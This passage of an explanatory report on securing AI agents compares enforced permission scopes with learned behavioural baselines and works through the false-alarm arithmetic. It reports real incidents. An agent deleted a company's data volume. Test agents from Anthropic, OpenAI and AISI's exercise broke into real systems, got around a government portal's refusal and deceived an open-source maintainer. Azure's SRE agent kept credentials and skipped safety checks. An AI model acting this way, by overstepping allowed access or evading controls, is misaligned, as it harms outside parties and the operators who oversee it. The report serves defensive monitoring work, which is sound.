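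The written boundary was a set of instructions to the model. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user requests them. The rule doesn't literally cover storage volumes, but the agent treated the deletion as a breach of it. No software enforced the rule. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but says Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations, so this one could also delete volumes.

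Crane mentions no record of the agent's normal behaviour. The loss was obvious without one, and Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Crane's post gives one side's account, written about 30 hours later while the data was still missing. Railway later helped to recover data and patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

This case supports declared scopes more strongly than learned baselines. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. A list of permitted tools at a gateway might not have prevented it, because the agent reached Railway through an ordinary shell command, and a coding agent needs the shell. A baseline of the token's use could have flagged its first deletion if there were enough earlier calls for comparison, but the alert would have arrived after the data was gone unless the monitor also held the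 call back.

### Two sets of security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which the stated boundary was false. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In six runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents date from April.

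The prompt described the network but did not prohibit anything or limit where the model could look. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. The models' behaviour gives some reason to doubt this. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only an internal research model stopped after establishing that its target was real. Blocking connections outside the test network would have made these judgements unnecessary.

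Anthropic had the records of 141,006 runs to learn from, but started to review them only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. One automated defence did act at the time. A public software registry removed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, but the package had already been online for about an hour and had run on 15 real systems.

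A baseline would have needed to track the right features to find these runs. Attacking computers is normal in such an exercise, so a profile of the agents' actions might have shown nothing unusual. The addresses they contacted would have been more informative, because a normal run stays inside the test network. But only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, so a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would have raised about 141 false alarms and at most six real ones.

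The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, partly by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

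The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's technical report as saying that these agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". According to AISI, it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. A monitor can't enforce an unwritten rule, so the first step towards a declared scope would have been to decide which outside sites the exercise required.

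AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for up to three days. The monitoring covered the institute's systems in general and was not designed to watch agents.

A fixed rule against anonymity networks would also have caught the traffic that AISI calls anomalous, so the alert doesn't show that a learned baseline was needed. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might not have triggered either the rule or a baseline. AISI now plans to add both kinds of protection. It will restrict what agents in these exercises can reach, as it already does in its other tests, and monitor runs live so that it can flag or block actions outside the agents'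 scope.

The two disclosures also show how uncertain the base rate of misbehaviour is. Agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs, but broke into real systems in only 0.004% of the runs Anthropic reviewed. AISI counted a wider range of actions, its task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten AISI runs with misbehaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, and OpenAI stresses that its models were running with reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary deployment. A company can't rely on either figure to estimate how many of its alerts will be real.

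### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent by having it research public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Australia's Medicare statistics portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, denied the agent some of the information it requested. The agent then got around this enforced boundary, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, OpenAI says the agent reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence of access to patient data.

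The portal's access control refused the agent, but a flaw elsewhere in the site let it in, so the control did not meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of complete mediation. The boundary was also set by the website, not by the agent's operator. OpenAI could have given the agent a scope of its own, but a simple list of permitted websites would probably have included the portal, which publishes the kind of statistics the task needed. The scope would have had to limit the agent to ordinary page views and downloads, or make it leave a site that had refused it. A monitor could enforce either rule, but the second would also end a session after a harmless refusal, such as one caused by a mistyped address.

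OpenAI had a record of the run but found the breach only in a later review. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. The documents show OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August.

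OpenAI took another month to warn Services Australia. It sent an email on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, according to Information Age. A live detector at OpenAI could have removed most of the first delay but would not have shortened the others.

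### How Microsoft moved the policy outside the agent

Microsoft's engineers have described four smaller failures of the same kind in Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. None involved an attacker. In one, the agent's access token expired, so it got a researcher to log in and kept the resulting credentials, bypassing the software that was supposed to supply them. In another, it had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public website. In a third, it found a customer's secret credential in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.

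In the fourth case, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Here the agent itself made the mistake of trusting a clean record. A monitor with a written rule requiring all five results would have blocked the shutdown.

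Microsoft responded by putting the controls where the agent can't inspect or change them. The agent's code now runs in an isolated virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default, and credentials stay outside it. When a program in the machine needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder, which a proxy at the boundary swaps for a real credential after checking the request. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If PocketOS's token had been a placeholder like this, the agent would have found nothing useful in the file.

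A third control limits what the agent may do unattended. It can read freely, but a person must approve any changes, and the system blocks deletions. The fourth adjusts the other three to the person who gives the task, so that someone with few rights can't use the agent's greater ones.

Microsoft considers requiring approval for every change too blunt, because a restart may be routine on one machine and disastrous on another. It is building a guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how strong the evidence for it is, and lets low-risk actions proceed without approval. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design. The guard would reduce the number of prompts, but its judgements could be wrong, as they sometimes were in Claude Code's auto mode, which Microsoft cites as a similar approach.

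The account is Microsoft's description of its own product and gives no failure rates from before or after the changes. Microsoft acknowledges two gaps, which it says it has closed. The system blocked an action through one tool but left it available through another route. An outside tool server could also expand what its tools did after Microsoft had connected it, without anything detecting the change.

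### Baselines in commercial practice

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the most specific published advice on baselines. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent before relying on anomaly detection. This data includes how often the agent picks each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes, and how often it completes a task or hands it to a person. AWS recommends investigating slow performance automatically, sending odd behaviour to a human reviewer, and sending anything relevant to security straight to the people who handle emergencies.

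AWS advises updating the baseline continually, using a weekly window for agents under active development and a monthly or longer one for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. But an updating baseline can come to treat gradual misconduct as normal, as in Fernandez's simulation, and AWS does not say how to keep such misconduct out of the window.

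A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, covers what to do after a serious alert. The software first saves the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations for investigators. It then attaches a rule to the agent's account that denies every action, because if the program were only stopped, someone could restart it with the same permissions. Next, it notifies the systems that depend on the agent so they can switch to a fallback. More than one person should have to authorise restoring the agent, and AWS recommends rehearsing the procedure every quarter.

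The aim is to isolate an agent within minutes. That might have limited the harm in AISI's runs, which went on for days, but not in PocketOS's case. Automatic isolation also makes false alarms more disruptive. On the busy day after a holiday, the support agent's refund count exceeded its threshold although nothing was wrong. If that alert had triggered isolation, every customer would have had to wait for a human colleague on an already busy day. AWS suggests metrics for a customer-support agent that should work better, including how many emails it sends and how often it retrieves records across customers. The second would reveal the agent browsing unconnected records, unless it was already doing so during the two to four weeks of data collection.

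Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, combines statistics with a language model. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes three layers. A lightweight first pass scans all of an agent's traffic and flags statistically unusual sessions. A language model then checks those sessions in full for problems. If a case needs closer study, a third layer examines the individual tool calls.

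In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first pass flags the session for its volume and repetition, the model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping, and the system reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%. Whether this is scraping depends on the user, since an employee doing a stocktake might make the same request. One recommended response is to add an authorisation check for bulk access, which would give the declared scope a rule covering the behaviour that was flagged as an anomaly.

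Two stages in a row reduce false alarms but also miss more. If the first pass flags a share *r*₁ of harmful sessions and *f*₁ of harmless ones, and the model confirms shares *r*₂ and *f*₂ of those it receives, the whole system flags

*r* = *r*₁*r*₂ and *f* = *f*₁*f*₂.

Suppose the first pass flags 80% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones, and the language model then confirms 90% of the flagged harmful sessions and 5% of the flagged harmless ones. The system then catches 72% of all harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. However good the language model is, it can't catch the 20% of harmful sessions that the first pass misses, because it only receives flagged sessions. The first pass would probably miss a $30 refund to the wrong claimant, because such a refund is statistically ordinary.

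These rates are invented, and the article gives no measured ones. Google's analysis runs alongside the agent and does not delay the request it is examining. The product is mainly a detector, but developers can use its findings to block later tool calls or stop a later turn. Google is also working on letting customers write their own detectors, partly as fixed rules, and test them on past traffic.

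### Official guidance and a draft standard

Governments have so far responded more to the incidents than to the choice between safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice on the opportunities and risks of agentic AI on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face during a test. The Medicare breach had happened five weeks before the notice, but the agency did not learn of it until September.

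HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including a new regulator and a deadline for companies to report harm caused by their AI. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that until such a law exists, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose these incidents. A reporting deadline would address the month-long delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would not help anyone detect a breach sooner.

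*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for monitoring agents' behaviour. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the IETF as an independent draft. It is not an IETF standard, and its stated expiry date was 17 October 2026.

The draft proposes fixes for several weaknesses of learned baselines. Every recorded event carries a signature, a sequence number and a fingerprint of the previous event, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. The software must also record changes to the code or model as signed events, so that an analyst can tell a legitimate update from unexplained drift. If one agent delegates work to another, the second must not have a wider scope than the first. This last rule adds a declared limit to a design otherwise based on baselines.

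Against gradual poisoning, Sharif requires two baselines, a rolling one that covers about 24 hours and a long-term one that covers about 90 days. A growing gap between them is itself a reason for an alert. Suppose the support agent starts to read unconnected customers' records in every session, and both baselines are plain averages over windows that move forward daily. After one day the short baseline consists entirely of the new behaviour. After *d* days the long one contains a share *d*/90 of it, so the gap between them is

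1 − *d*/90.

The gap is still 90% after nine days and 50% after 45 days, which gives the company weeks to notice. After 90 days it is zero, and the browsing counts as normal under both baselines. Misconduct that builds up slowly would produce a smaller gap from the start. The draft also recommends comparing each agent with similar ones, which helps unless they have all picked up the same habit.

### What security teams report

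Two surveys suggest that neither safeguard works well yet at most companies. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees and published the results in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. About half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Respondents most often cited false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles.

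Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour in software identities, which include agents, than in people, although fewer of them monitor agents against a baseline. IT Brew reports that 87% considered baselining mostly or fully operational, while 43.6% had trouble defining normal behaviour for agents. When they gave the more confident answers, respondents may have been thinking of scheduled backups and service accounts, which do the same thing every day. Abnormal AI also gains from the finding that 43% plan to make agents their biggest investment in behavioural monitoring.

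The other survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), is about permissions. Only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said this happens occasionally or sometimes. The alliance is a non-profit industry body, but the page promotes its training courses and recommends the kinds of control that many security companies sell.

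The figures cover only the violations that organisations have noticed. A company that doesn't check its agents' calls could report that it knows of no violations, so the 8% may include some of the least careful companies. Many of the reported violations probably broke limits that were "intended" but not enforced. The alliance's example is a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but emails one for a quote. A monitor enforcing that limit would have blocked the email. In the same survey, 58% said that detecting and responding to an incident takes five hours or longer.

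### Combining the two, step by step

The two safeguards can work together in a sequence. Some of the steps have experimental support, and others are so far only advice.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Enforce a written scope from the first day | Experiments support it, including the tests of Progent and of Kanchi's monitor. |
| 2. Log every call, including refused ones | Practice supports it. Anthropic and OpenAI both found their incidents in stored records, though weeks or months late. |
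| 3. Learn normal behaviour within the scope | Experiments support baselines for agents with fixed workflows. The evidence is much weaker for varied tasks. |
| 4. Alert on departures, and isolate the agent if they are serious | Detection did well in TraceAegis's red-team exercise. AWS gives no results for its isolation procedure. |
| 5. Remove permissions the agent doesn't use | Advice, although several products draft scopes from logs. |
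| 6. Relearn after each change of model or tools | Detectors did much worse on unfamiliar tools and tasks, which supports the need to relearn. The procedure itself is advice. |

The order matters because the scope improves the data that the baseline learns from. If the support company enforces the four permissions from the start, the agent can't read unconnected customers' records, so the habit can't become part of its baseline. The log still shows the attempts. The company should exclude these refused calls from the baseline but track their number, because a sudden increase may mean that the agent is under attack or that the scope lacks a permission the agent needs.

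The baseline still has to learn how the agent uses its permissions, including how often tickets end in a refund and what the agent reads before it issues one. A baseline that treated everything in the scope as normal would add nothing to the scope check.

A short calculation shows what the second safeguard adds. Let *q* be the share of harmful calls that fall outside the scope, and *r* the share of the remaining harmful calls that the baseline catches. If the monitor blocks everything outside the scope, the share that nobody stops or notices is

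(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

With *q* = 60% and *r* = 30%, that share is 28%, compared with 40% for the scope alone. The 12 percentage points the baseline adds are less valuable than the scope's 60, because the company usually learns of the calls the baseline flags only after they have run. Published detection rates probably overstate *r*, because a good scope would already have blocked many of the calls in the test cases, including TraceAegis's.

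Step 5 uses the log to tighten the scope. If PocketOS's token had only ever managed domains, a review of its use would have shown that it didn't need permission to delete volumes, and someone could have removed that permission before the accident. According to Crane, however, Railway's tokens could not be restricted in this way. Narrowing the scope also requires a person who knows about rare duties, such as the January export. A clean record should never widen the scope automatically.

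The last step may be the hardest to maintain. A new model or tool makes the old profile unreliable, and AWS advises allowing two to four weeks to build a new one. If the support company changes its agent every 30 days, the baseline is incomplete 47% to 93% of the time, leaving the scope as the only dependable safeguard during those periods. The company could lower the refund limit during those weeks and send larger refunds to a colleague. It could also replay old tickets in a sandbox before each release, so that the new version starts with a provisional profile.
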